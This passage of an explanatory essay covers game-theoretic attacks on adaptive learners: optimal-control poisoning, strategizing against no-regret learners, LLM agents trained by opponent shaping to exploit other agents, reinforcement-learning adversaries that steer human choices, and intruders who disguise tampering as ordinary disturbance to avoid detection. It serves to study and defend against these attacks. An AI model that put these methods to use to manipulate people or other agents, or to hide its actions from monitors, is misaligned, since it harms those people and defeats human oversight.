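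That is well above the game's value of 0.48, and no plan can do better against this target in the long run. A message has a 90% chance only if it is m1 and m1's share is still below 0.3. So at most about three messages in ten can have that chance, and the rest have at most a 60% chance.

The plan sends m1 and m2 in the same 3-to-7 ratio as the minimax mixture, so the whole gain from 0.48 to 0.69 comes from the order of the messages. The target responds only to the totals, as if the attacker sent each message with some fixed probability. The Bayesian attacker makes the same kind of mistake when it models the target as fixed.

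The order also makes the plan risky, because anyone who recognises the pattern can predict every message. A target that did so would apply f2 to each m1 and f1 to each m2, and the attacker's success rate would fall to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is worse than sending m2 every time. The attacker needs to be confident that the target is following its counting rule and not pretending to.

### Attacks as optimal control

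Engineers have a general method for steering a system whose behaviour they can predict. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, applies it to attacks on learners. Write w for the learner's state at a given time, u for the attacker's input, and h for the learner's update rule. The state then changes according to

$$w_{t+1} = h(w_t, u_t)$$

and the attacker chooses the inputs that minimise a total cost:

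$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}} \; g_T(w_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(w_t, u_t)$$

The *running cost* g_t is the attacker's penalty at each step, and the *terminal cost* g_T measures how far the final state is from the one the attacker wanted. In the example, the state is the pair of message counts, the input is the next message, and the running cost is the chance that the target stops that message.

Zhu's examples are more realistic. One is a model that learns from one training item at a time. The state is the model's weights, the input is the next training item, and the update rule is a step of gradient descent. The attacker is penalized for altering items too visibly and for ending up with a model unlike the intended one. If the model instead trains once on a whole dataset, the control problem has only one step. Zhu points out that this one-step problem is equivalent to a Stackelberg game in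 which the training procedure is the follower.

In another example, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, and the attacker can tamper with the reward the learner sees. The attacker incurs a penalty of u² for adding u to a reward, and a fixed penalty each time the learner picks an option other than the one the attacker wants. That option doesn't have to be the worst one for the learner, so the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed.

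*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) describes an attack on a forecaster that predicts a quantity, such as a price or demand, from its last few values. The attacker nudges the quantity itself to make the forecasts follow a chosen path, with as little nudging as possible. If the quantity evolves by a known linear rule, control theory gives an exact formula for the best nudge at each moment. If the rule is nonlinear, the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again.

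The attacker doesn't need to know at the start how the environment and the forecaster behave. Chen and Zhu's attacker first watches without interfering, then fits linear models of both to recent observations and refits them at every step. Their forecaster is mostly a fixed formula rather than a learner, but its output depends on history, which the attacker partly influences.

Zhu describes attacks on learners as "largely non-game theoretic", which fits these cases because the learner doesn't model how its data were produced. If the attacker doesn't fully know the update rule, Zhu suggests either planning for the worst-case rule, as in robust control, or probing the learner and using reinforcement learning to improve the attack. As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how much any outsider can control the learner's state.

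### How low regret protects a learner

A target can defend itself against this kind of planning without knowing that anyone is planning. The key quantity is *regret*, which is how much worse a learner did than the best single action would have done in hindsight. If $r_{a,t}$ is the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and $a_t$ is the action the learner took, the regret over n rounds is

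$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_{a,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_{a_t,t}$$

The target that counted messages had a high regret of 0.21 per round. When three in every ten messages were m1s, it let through 69%, while using either check every time would have let through 48%.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this problem affects any learner that doesn't randomise, not just one that uses this counting rule, because an opponent can predict its actions. In the worst case, the opponent gives the learner's next action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum.

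*Exponential weights* is a standard rule that avoids this. The learner chooses each action at random, with a probability proportional to

$$(1+\epsilon)^{\text{total past payoff of the action}}$$

for payoffs between 0 and 1. Actions that have done well become more likely, but only gradually if ε is small. Hartline gives a bound for k actions and n rounds. With a suitable ε, the expected regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For a target with two checks, that is about 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. A learner whose regret per round shrinks towards zero like this, whatever its opponent does, is called a *no-regret* learner.

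In a zero-sum game, an attacker can't average much more than the value of the game against a target with low regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) give a short proof in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. In the example, however the attacker chose its messages and whatever share of them were m1, one of the two checks would have let through at most 48% of all the messages if the target had always used it. Because the target has low regret, it did almost as well as it would have with the better check, so the attacker's average is at most 0.48 plus the target's regret.

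So over 10,000 rounds against exponential weights, even an attacker who knows the learning rule completely can't average more than about 0.50. The minimax mixture gets 0.48 with no planning. Over 100 rounds the bound is looser, at 0.65, so an attacker who knows the rule may still benefit while the target is inexperienced.

### Commitment when interests differ

Low regret offers less protection when the game isn't zero-sum. In the version of the example where using f2 adds 0.2 to the target's loss, because f2 blocks some genuine messages, the attacker succeeds 48% of the time in equilibrium. But suppose the attacker commits to sending m1 at random just under half the time, for long enough that the target learns this. The target then does slightly better with f1, which lets through about 60% of attacks.

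That 0.60 is the attacker's *Stackelberg value*, the most it can get by committing to a mixture when the target makes its best reply. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing nearly the same mixture every round, over enough rounds. The target isn't worse off in this example. Its total loss is also 0.60 in equilibrium, where part of the loss comes from blocking genuine messages instead of from successful attacks.

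An attacker can get no more than the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner with only two actions, but may get much more from one with three. In Deng and colleagues' example below, each pair gives the attacker's payoff first and the learner's second, and ε is a very small bonus.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't average more than 0 by committing to a fixed mix of moves, because if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

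Suppose the attacker plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. The learner follows exponential weights or a similar rule that favours whichever action has the best total payoff so far.

1. During the first half, Left builds up a small positive total, Right stays at 0 and Middle falls steadily. The learner plays Left, and the attacker gets nothing.
2. When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its small lead. The learner moves to Right, and the attacker starts to collect 2 per round.
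3. Middle is now the best reply, but it has half a game of losses to make up. Its total gets back to 0 only as the game ends.

The attacker's payoff averages about 1 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. To get this, it has to earn nothing for half the game while it fills the learner's memory with data that will soon be out of date.

The learner did nothing wrong by the usual measure, because its total was about 0 and no single action would have given it more.

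### Swap regret and policy regret

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure that does detect the mistake. It asks how much the learner could have gained by a rule such as "every time I played Right, I should have played Middle". With π standing for a rule that replaces each action by some action, it is

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( r_{\pi(a_t),t} - r_{a_t,t} \right)$$

Whenever the learner played Right in the example, the attacker was playing Bottom, so Middle would have earned the learner 1 instead of 0. The swap regret is therefore about half a point per round. A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it uses. As Hartline explains, when it moves to Right it starts a new record, which immediately shows that Middle would be doing better, and it stops playing Right before the attacker can profit.

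Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret holds the attacker to its Stackelberg value in every finite game where the players know the payoffs. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse by constructing, for any learner without low swap regret, a game in which an attacker can beat its Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't shrink with time. Defenders can use a known method to convert an existing no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

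The first result of this kind came from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), in which Mark Braverman and co-authors study auctions where the buyer learns how to bid. They show that against the common learning rules, the seller can extract everything the goods are worth to the buyer, which is more than a monopolist could normally charge. But they also construct a no-regret rule that limits the seller to roughly what repeating the best single auction would earn.

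Low swap regret is a limited defence. Hartline gives a game in which the follower prefers one action to another by a tiny amount ε, while the leader cares a great deal which one it takes. A follower with swap regret r per round can then concede a fraction r/ε of what is at stake. If ε is 0.01, a follower with regret 0.005 can concede half, so it may take a very long time to become protected. In games where players have private information or move in several stages, even vanishing swap regret isn't enough, and the learner has to meet stronger conditions.

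A learner may also do worse by aiming for low swap regret, a stricter standard than ordinary low regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds games in which a player whose opponent has low swap regret does at least as well, and sometimes better, with only ordinary low regret. An attacker who faces several learners at once can lose its usual guarantee of at least its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a case with two learners where this happens.

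Both kinds of regret take the attacker's past moves as given. *Policy regret* compares the learner's result with what it would have got if it had used one action from the start and the attacker had reacted to that. Suppose the attacker in the zero-sum example would have noticed a target that always used the same check, and sent the message that check is weakest against. Always using f1 would then have let through 90%, and always using f2 60%. The target that counted messages let through 69%, so its policy regret is 0.09 per round, less than half its ordinary regret of 0.21. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, because some opponent might punish it forever for its first move.

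Computation limits the attacker as well. If a learner chooses actions by their total past payoffs, the attacker can summarise its state by the differences between those totals, which number one fewer than the actions. Deng and colleagues reduce finding the best plan to steering that state, but in 2019 they left open how to solve that problem, even inefficiently. Nor can the attacker safely assume that the two sides will reach a Nash equilibrium, because under standard assumptions, as Hartline notes, no algorithm can find one in reasonable time in every two-player game.

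### Who leads when both sides adapt

An attacker who commits to a mixture and waits for the target to learn it becomes the Stackelberg leader, even though nobody set an order of moves. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how often each side adapts, and that the slower side leads.

They illustrate this with spam. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the filter's owner has to choose one that will still work after they've adapted. Suppose instead that the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week. Emails designed to beat the current filter will face a different one within hours, so the spammers should choose emails that will do well against the filter after it has retrained on them.

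Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have done something like this. Zrnic and colleagues cite reports of drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage, then came back once fares had risen. They were exploiting how quickly the algorithm reacted.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if a classifier's owner updates much more slowly than the people being classified, the two sides end up at the equilibrium where the owner leads. If the owner updates much faster, they end up at the one where the people lead. The proof assumes that the people use no-regret learning and that the owner can measure how fast they adapt. In a standard classification model, both sides do better when the people lead.

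Fast retraining therefore both helps and hurts a defender. It shortens the life of each successful attack, but it also gives a patient attacker a follower that reacts promptly and predictably. In the example with the cost of 0.2, an attacker who leads succeeds 60% of the time. If the target leads instead, its best commitment is to apply f1 40% of the time, and the attacker succeeds 48% of the time. The target's total loss is 0.60 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the attacker from leading unless it has underestimated the harm from a successful attack.

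### Learning to shape another learner

When several reinforcement learners interact, the simplest treat the others as a fixed part of the environment. In *opponent shaping*, a learner tries to do better by influencing how the others learn.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces how opponent-shaping methods developed. LOLA, from 2018, includes the opponent's learning rule in the agent's own, so the agent calculates how a change in its behaviour would affect the opponent's next update before making it. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners learn to defect. But LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only one update ahead.

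M-FOS, from 2022, removes both restrictions by treating a long series of games as one game. The opponent learns between the small games. The shaping agent is scored on the whole series, so it can discover by trial and error that a sacrifice now changes the opponent in a way that raises its total later. M-FOS needs two levels of agent, one to play and one to shape the opponent. A later method, SHAPER, merges them into a single network with a memory.

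Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and had each pick its move by producing a single token. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the previous round, and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated only after five such episodes, so its score reflected several rounds of learning by its opponent. After training, each pair played 100 more games. These are the average rewards per round:

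| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less until it was taking nearly everything. Opponents that began by defecting more needed a longer spell of cooperation first, but the outcome was much the same. Showing one agent a summary of the current episode did not produce the effect without training it as a shaper.

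The matching pennies result is the most informative, because the game is zero-sum and its value is 0. The shaper won equally often on heads and on tails, so an opponent that always played heads would have averaged about 0 against the same moves. The actual opponent's regret was therefore nearly one point per round. A no-regret learner could not have kept losing at that rate. The opponent used PPO, a common method for training language models, which evidently did not prevent these losses.

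Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can take a smaller, safe reward by hunting hare. Pairs without a shaper settled for hare in 90% of runs, while pairs with one always learned to hunt the stag. It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model on games with two moves each, and the agents couldn't talk to each other.

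### Steering human choices

An attacker who doesn't know a person's update rule can estimate one from data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. They then trained a reinforcement-learning adversary to manipulate that network. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online, using the network to track each person's likely state of mind.

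In the first experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a happy or a sad face after each choice. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The training data came from 484 people. In a test with 157 new volunteers, people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

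The adversary did this through timing. It placed rewards on the favoured square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Once someone had settled on the favoured square, it rewarded them only occasionally, saving rewards in case they strayed. If people tended to try the other square once and go back, it put a reward on that square just after they had left. As with the target that counted messages, the totals were perfectly balanced, and the adversary steered people through the order of the rewards.

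The adversary's success depended on having the right model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it succeeded 73% of the time. Its success rate fell to 58% against the network that imitated humans. The adversary trained for humans succeeded 55% of the time against Q-learning.

The other two experiments tested different kinds of control:

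- **Timing of signals.** People had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare signals came, and it couldn't see how anyone was responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random.
- **Trust.** In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot early on, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. An adversary trained for fairness narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

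The effect on errors is small, but that adversary had very limited means of influencing people. A bigger limitation is that the adversary was hidden from the participants. The experiments show that people who are learning about their surroundings can be steered, but don't test what people do once they suspect it.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same framework to four older language models, replacing the squares with a story about looking for gold on two planets. Even without an adversary, the models were more rigid than people. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, found a reward and stayed with that planet, while people kept switching after a run of failures. A learner that stops exploring is easy to predict, and it won't notice if rewards move elsewhere.

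Reward totals aren't a reliable way to detect this sort of steering, since the adversary in the squares experiment kept them equal. *Attractor Inversion* proposes auditing the learner instead. The audit fits a network to people's choices and examines where the network settles if the same outcome keeps recurring. The network has four internal units, which makes it small enough to analyse completely. In the two-option task, the adversary significantly changed only where the network settles when no reward comes.

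## The same problem in robust control

Control engineers face a version of the attacker's problem. An autopilot has to keep an aircraft on course without knowing exactly how the aircraft will respond or what the wind will do. The autopilot, or *controller*, corresponds to the attacker because it chooses inputs to get a desired result. The aircraft corresponds to the target, and whatever the controller can't predict about its response is the *disturbance*. Zhu's work on attacking learners used the same mapping, but mostly for targets with a known update rule. Robust control concentrates on the disturbance and often treats it as an opponent in a game.

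### Three designs for an unknown system

A system with a single step is enough to compare the main approaches. Let x₀ be the aircraft's distance from its course, u the correction and w a push from the wind, so that

$$x_1 = x_0 + u + w$$

Errors and corrections are both costly, so the controller wants to keep x₁² + u² low.

*Stochastic control* gives w a probability distribution, which corresponds to the Bayesian attacker's prior. If w is zero on average, the expected cost is (x₀ + u)² + u² plus the variance of w. The best correction is then u = −0.5x₀, however strong the wind is. According to Başar and Bernhard's *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (2008), two approaches dominated the 1960s and early 1970s. One was stochastic control with bell-curve disturbances, and the other allowed for small departures from an assumed model.

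*Adaptive control* learns about a fixed but unknown system while controlling it, like the attacker who used the first reply to choose the second message. Suppose the aircraft is on course and the last push was +1. A controller that predicts the same push again sets u = −0.5. The cost is then 0.5 if the next push is +1, compared with 1 for doing nothing, but 2.5 if the next push is −1.

In *robust control*, a designer looks for the best guarantee over a set of possible disturbances, as the minimax attacker looks for one over possible checks. Başar and Bernhard trace the term "minimax controller" to the statistical decision theory of the 1950s, which was Wald's field. The early work produced no general method, partly because the theory of games that unfold over time was still new.

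### H-infinity control as a game

Suppose an opponent chooses the wind and wants the controller's cost to be high. With no restraint, the opponent would make w as large as possible, so it has to pay a price g for each unit of w². The controller minimises, and the opponent maximises,

$$J = x_1^2 + u^2 - g\,w^2$$

1. For a given u, and provided g is above 1, J is highest when w = (x₀ + u)/(g − 1).
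2. Putting this w back into the formula gives J = k(x₀ + u)² + u², where k = g/(g − 1).
3. The controller's best choice is therefore u = −kx₀/(1 + k), which makes J equal to kx₀²/(1 + k).

This gives a guarantee for every possible wind: x₁² + u² can't exceed kx₀²/(1 + k) + gw².

| Price g | Correction u | Most the cost can be | Cost if there is no wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.50x₀ | 0.50x₀² + a very large multiple of w² | 0.50x₀² |
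| 2 | −0.67x₀ | 0.67x₀² + 2w² | 0.56x₀² |
| 1.25 | −0.83x₀ | 0.83x₀² + 1.25w² | 0.72x₀² |
| 1 | −x₀ | x₀² + w² | x₀² |

Lowering the penalty g on wind lets the opponent push harder, so the controller corrects more strongly and accepts a higher cost when there is little wind. When g is very large, the penalty discourages the opponent from using wind, and the controller acts as the stochastic one does. When g is below 1, no correction gives a finite guarantee, because a strong enough push adds more to the cost than the penalty subtracts. When g is exactly 1, only u = −x₀ gives a finite guarantee.

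When there are many steps and the aircraft starts on course, g limits the ratio of the total cost to the total squared disturbance. *H-infinity control*, named after the norm that measures this ratio, tries to make it small. Finding the smallest possible ratio is numerically difficult. Frazzoli (2011), in *H∞ Synthesis*, recommends choosing a level first and then looking for a controller that achieves it. That second step is again a zero-sum game in which the disturbance is penalized.

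In the one-step game with g above 1, it makes no difference who moves first. The cost is convex in u and concave in w, so the minimax theorem applies without randomising. An engineer can publish the autopilot's program, and an opponent who has read it can do no more damage than the guarantee allows. The attacker in the messages-and-checks example, however, has to randomise because there is no message halfway between m1 and m2.

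The order starts to matter if the wind has a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Suppose the aircraft is 1 unit off course and the wind w can be anything from −2 to 2. If the wind comes second, the controller's best correction is −1, and a wind of 2 in either direction brings the cost to 5. If the wind comes first and the controller can see it, the controller can keep the cost to at most 4.5.

*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) reports that this gap held the field up for decades. Soviet researchers had formulated control as a game against a limited disturbance by the early 1960s, but in most cases of interest the answer depended on which side moved first. Interest revived in the 1980s, when George Zames restated the problem in terms of the H-infinity norm. Most of the research that followed assumed a system that starts exactly on target.

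Mannini and Rawlings solve the finite-horizon problem for a linear system that can start in any state, with a fixed budget for the total squared disturbance. At each step, the controller solves a one-variable problem to find the penalty weight on the disturbance, then computes the correction from a formula. Near the target, the best policy is the standard H-infinity controller. Further away, this weight depends on the state, and the correction is no longer a fixed multiple of the error.

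The one-step example works the same way. If the wind is at most b, the right penalty weight is (1 + |x₀|/b)/2 when the aircraft is more than b off course, and 1 when it is closer. For an aircraft 3 units off course in wind of at most 1, the penalty weight is 2 and the correction is −2.

### Between one model and the worst case

A controller may have a probability model that is probably about right but could be somewhat wrong. *Risk-sensitive control* keeps the model but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Instead of the average cost, a common version minimises

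$$\theta \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp(\text{cost}/\theta)\right]$$

where P is the model and θ is a positive number. If θ is very large, this is almost the average cost. As θ falls, the worst outcomes count for more.

No adversary appears in this formula, but the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used an equivalent game to study decision-makers who distrust their own models. In the game, an opponent may replace P with any other distribution Q, but pays θ times the *relative entropy* D(Q‖P), which measures how easily data would reveal the difference. The two problems are the same because

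$$\max_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] - \theta\, D(Q \,\|\, P) \right\} = \theta \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp(\text{cost}/\theta)\right]$$

Suppose the controller's model of the wind is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s². The opponent's best Q is a wider bell curve whose mean is (x₀ + u)/(g − 1), with g = θ/(2s²). That mean equals the worst push from the H-infinity game, and the controller's best correction is also the same.

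For an aircraft 3 units off course, with s² = 1 and θ = 4, g is 2 and the correction is −2. If the model is right, the expected loss is 6, compared with 5.5 for the stochastic controller's correction of −1.5. Under the distribution the opponent would choose, the expected loss is 10, compared with 10.5 for the stochastic controller. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that Q would be hard to distinguish from P with the available data, which limits the opponent to errors that the controller might have missed.

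The same penalty gives the attacker in the running example a range of strategies between Bayes and minimax. If the prior over f1 and f2 is even, and an opponent can shift those probabilities for a penalty of θ times the relative entropy, the attacker's best probability of sending m1 is 0.3 + 0.41θ, up to a maximum of 1.

| θ | Probability of sending m1 | Success if the prior is right | Guaranteed success |
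|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 1.73 or more | 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The attacker who hedged between a coin-tossing target and one that reacts perfectly jumped from 0.3 to 1 at a single threshold. Here the change is gradual, because the opponent's penalty is small for small errors in the prior and large for large ones. But going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 adds only 0.04 if the prior is right, and it lowers the guarantee by 0.16.

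One drawback of relative entropy is that the opponent can never use an outcome to which the model gives zero probability. *Minimax control of ambiguous linear stochastic systems using the Wasserstein metric* (2020) uses a distance that accounts for how far the opponent moves probability, so the opponent can use new outcomes if they lie near old ones. The link with H-infinity control remains. If the observed disturbances average zero, the mean of the worst distribution is the worst disturbance in the H-infinity game.

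### Choosing a model once or at every step

The closest parallel to the dispute over fixed and adaptive targets is in *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the controller chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ. In the robust version, the controller knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and an imaginary opponent called *nature* picks the ones in that set that are worst for the controller.

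Two 2005 papers, by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, distinguished two models of nature. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's definitions. In the *static model*, nature has to use the same unknown probabilities every time the controller takes the same action in the same state, while in the *dynamic model* it may use different ones each time. Nature has more options in the dynamic model, so the controller's guarantee can never be higher there than in the static model.

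In the running example, static nature is a fixed target and dynamic nature is an adaptive one. The table shows the long-run success rate the attacker can guarantee. Nature's choice can depend on how the attacker chooses messages but not on the message itself, except where nature can set a separate check for each message.

| What nature can choose | Chooses once | Chooses again before every message |
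|---|---|---|
| f1 or f2 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| f1, f2 or a random mixture of them | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A separate check for each message | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the top row, an attacker facing static nature soon learns which check nature is using. The worse check for the attacker is f2, which m2 passes 60% of the time. If nature can mix, learning no longer helps, because nature can always use the target's minimax mixture. In the bottom row, nature can always apply the better check against each message, and learning this doesn't help the attacker either.

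The bottom row is an example of *sa-rectangularity*, where nature can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair separately. Iyengar proved that the static and dynamic guarantees are then equal. Once the controller fixes one rule for each state, nature faces an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui's version covers problems with a finite number of steps. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the gap between their two models shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

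Sa-rectangularity can give nature too much power. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shop that orders stock without knowing tomorrow's demand. Sa-rectangularity lets nature make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. *S-rectangularity* is a weaker condition, in which nature chooses separately for each state but can't adjust its choice to the action. Demand may then depend on how much is in stock, but not on what the shop has just ordered.

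With s-rectangularity, the static and dynamic guarantees are still equal if the controller can randomise and nature's set is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set includes every blend of its members). The middle row of the table meets this condition, but the top row doesn't.

Wang and colleagues give an example where the two guarantees differ. The controller chooses between two actions in a starting state. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad state with a reward of −1, and both states lead back to the start. The two possible models differ only in which action leads to the good state. Against static nature, the controller can try an action at random, then repeat it if it worked or switch if it didn't. This earns γ³/(1 − γ²) in total, or about 3.8 when γ is 0.9. Against dynamic nature, the best guarantee is zero.

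Even with a convex set, dynamic nature can do more harm than static nature if nature's choices in different states are tied together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a system with two states and one action, where the controller earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. Nature can send both states to the first state, send both to the second, or use any blend of these two rules. Dynamic nature can alternate between the two rules so that the state changes at every step and the controller earns nothing. Static nature has to keep the same rule or blend throughout, so with γ at 0.9 it can only hold the controller's total to about 5, out of a possible 10. If nature could choose separately for each state, static nature could always send the first state to the second and the second to the first, and the gap would disappear.

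Grand-Clément also distinguishes three kinds of dynamic nature, which choose after seeing the current state and the action, only the state, or neither. The first corresponds to the target that reads the message before choosing a check, and the second to the target that knows only the attacker's probabilities. In both cases, the controller has an optimal policy that never changes, because nature's past choices don't restrict its next one. If nature has to choose before seeing the state, the controller may need to change its policy over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy that changes over time guarantees 5/16, while the best unchanging policy guarantees 3/10.

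Planning against nature that keeps changing can thus be easier than planning against nature that is fixed but unknown. When nature is fixed, a controller may have to explore, remember what happened and act on it, and the best way to do this is hard to work out.

Wang and colleagues study how much adaptation matters for the controller and for nature. Each may use the whole history, use only the current state and time, or follow one unchanging rule, which makes nine combinations. The researchers check each combination in four settings to see whether the controller can plan one step at a time from the worst-case value of the next state. If it can, an unchanging rule works as well for the controller as any other, or comes arbitrarily close.

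Planning one step at a time works for all nine combinations with sa-rectangular sets. With s-rectangular sets, it works for all nine if the sets are convex and the controller can randomise, for seven if the sets aren't convex, and for six if the controller can't randomise. All five failures occur where the controller can adapt more than nature can.

For a controller that can learn and a nature that can't change, Wang and colleagues propose a policy close to adaptive control. It tries every action in every state enough times to estimate the probabilities, then acts on those estimates from then on. As γ approaches 1 and the future matters more, the average loss per step from exploring shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the controller can get from any state to any other under every model in the set, so no early experiment can trap it.

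### Where the analogy fails

A gust of wind has no goals, so the opponent in a control game is only a way to calculate a guarantee, and engineers who find the resulting design too cautious can reasonably shrink the set of disturbances. Wang and colleagues warn that an overly powerful adversary makes a controller prepare for situations that will never occur. A hostile target, however, looks for the worst case, which makes that case much more likely to occur. But a target's goals can also help the attacker, as when the target would have lost too much by using f2. Robust control has no equivalent of this or of the friendly machines that Ortega and Legg included among their bandits.

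The wind also doesn't depend on the autopilot's program, so engineers can measure gusts for a year, build a controller around the measurements and expect next year's gusts to be similar. The attacker who switched to m1 after months of seeing f1 also assumed that past behavior would continue, but the target could anticipate the switch.

The most serious difference is that an intelligent target can invent a response outside the set the attacker planned for. A robust controller's guarantee holds only within its set. Grand-Clément and Wang and colleagues both let nature respond to everything that has happened, but its options at each step always come from the same set. That is reasonable for friction or wind, which have physical limits. But if the target in the example developed a third check that let through only 10% of either message, the minimax attacker's guarantee would drop from 0.48 to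 0.10. The target has a reason to look for such a check, since the attacker has already prepared for the other two.

An intelligent opponent can also exploit the set without leaving it. Hespanha and Bopardikar's *Output-Feedback linear quadratic robust control under actuation and deception attacks* studies a controller that faces both natural disturbances and an intruder who tampers with its measurements and commands. The intruder knows the actual disturbance, but the controller knows only an upper limit on it. If no disturbance within that limit could have produced the measurements without tampering, the controller detects the attack and wins. The intruder therefore has to make the tampering look like ordinary disturbance.

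Because the two sides have different information, their equilibrium differs from the usual one, in which the order of moves makes no difference. The controller can still calculate a policy that limits the damage from any undetected attack, but the intruder can't plan its best attack in advance because the best attack depends on a command it hasn't yet seen.

Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha, in *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, extend this to a controller that has recorded data instead of a model. In their simulation of a moving object, they kept the assumed limit on the disturbance at 0.01 and varied the real disturbance. The intruder did the most damage when the real disturbance was close to zero, and less as it approached the limit, which left less room to hide an attack. A generous limit is the cautious choice for natural disturbances, but it makes an intruder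 harder to detect.

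## Targets that are neither fixed nor perfect opponents

Minimax prepares the attacker for a target that is hostile and predicts perfectly, but few real targets are both. A spam filter that updates twice a year barely reacts to anyone, and an employer's screening software is meant to let some applicants through. In the running example, the minimax mixture succeeds 48% of the time against all of these targets, which can be far less than the attacker could achieve with another strategy.

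### The price of caution

In the earlier hedge between a coin-tossing target and one that reacts perfectly, m1 was the better choice only when r, the chance of a reacting target, was below 0.2. Compared with sending m1 every time, the minimax mixture does 0.07 worse if the target is fixed and 0.28 better if it adapts. Because the possible gain is four times the possible loss, m1 is better only when the target is more than four times as likely to be fixed as to adapt.

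The more predictable a fixed target is, the higher the chance of adaptation the attacker can accept when sending m1. If the fixed target applies f1 with probability p instead of one half, m1 succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7p(1 − r), which exceeds 0.48 when p(1 − r) is above 0.4. The attacker should therefore send m1 if the chance of adaptation, r, is below about 56% when p is 0.9, but only if it is below about 11% when p is 0.45.

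### Betting on a model that may be wrong

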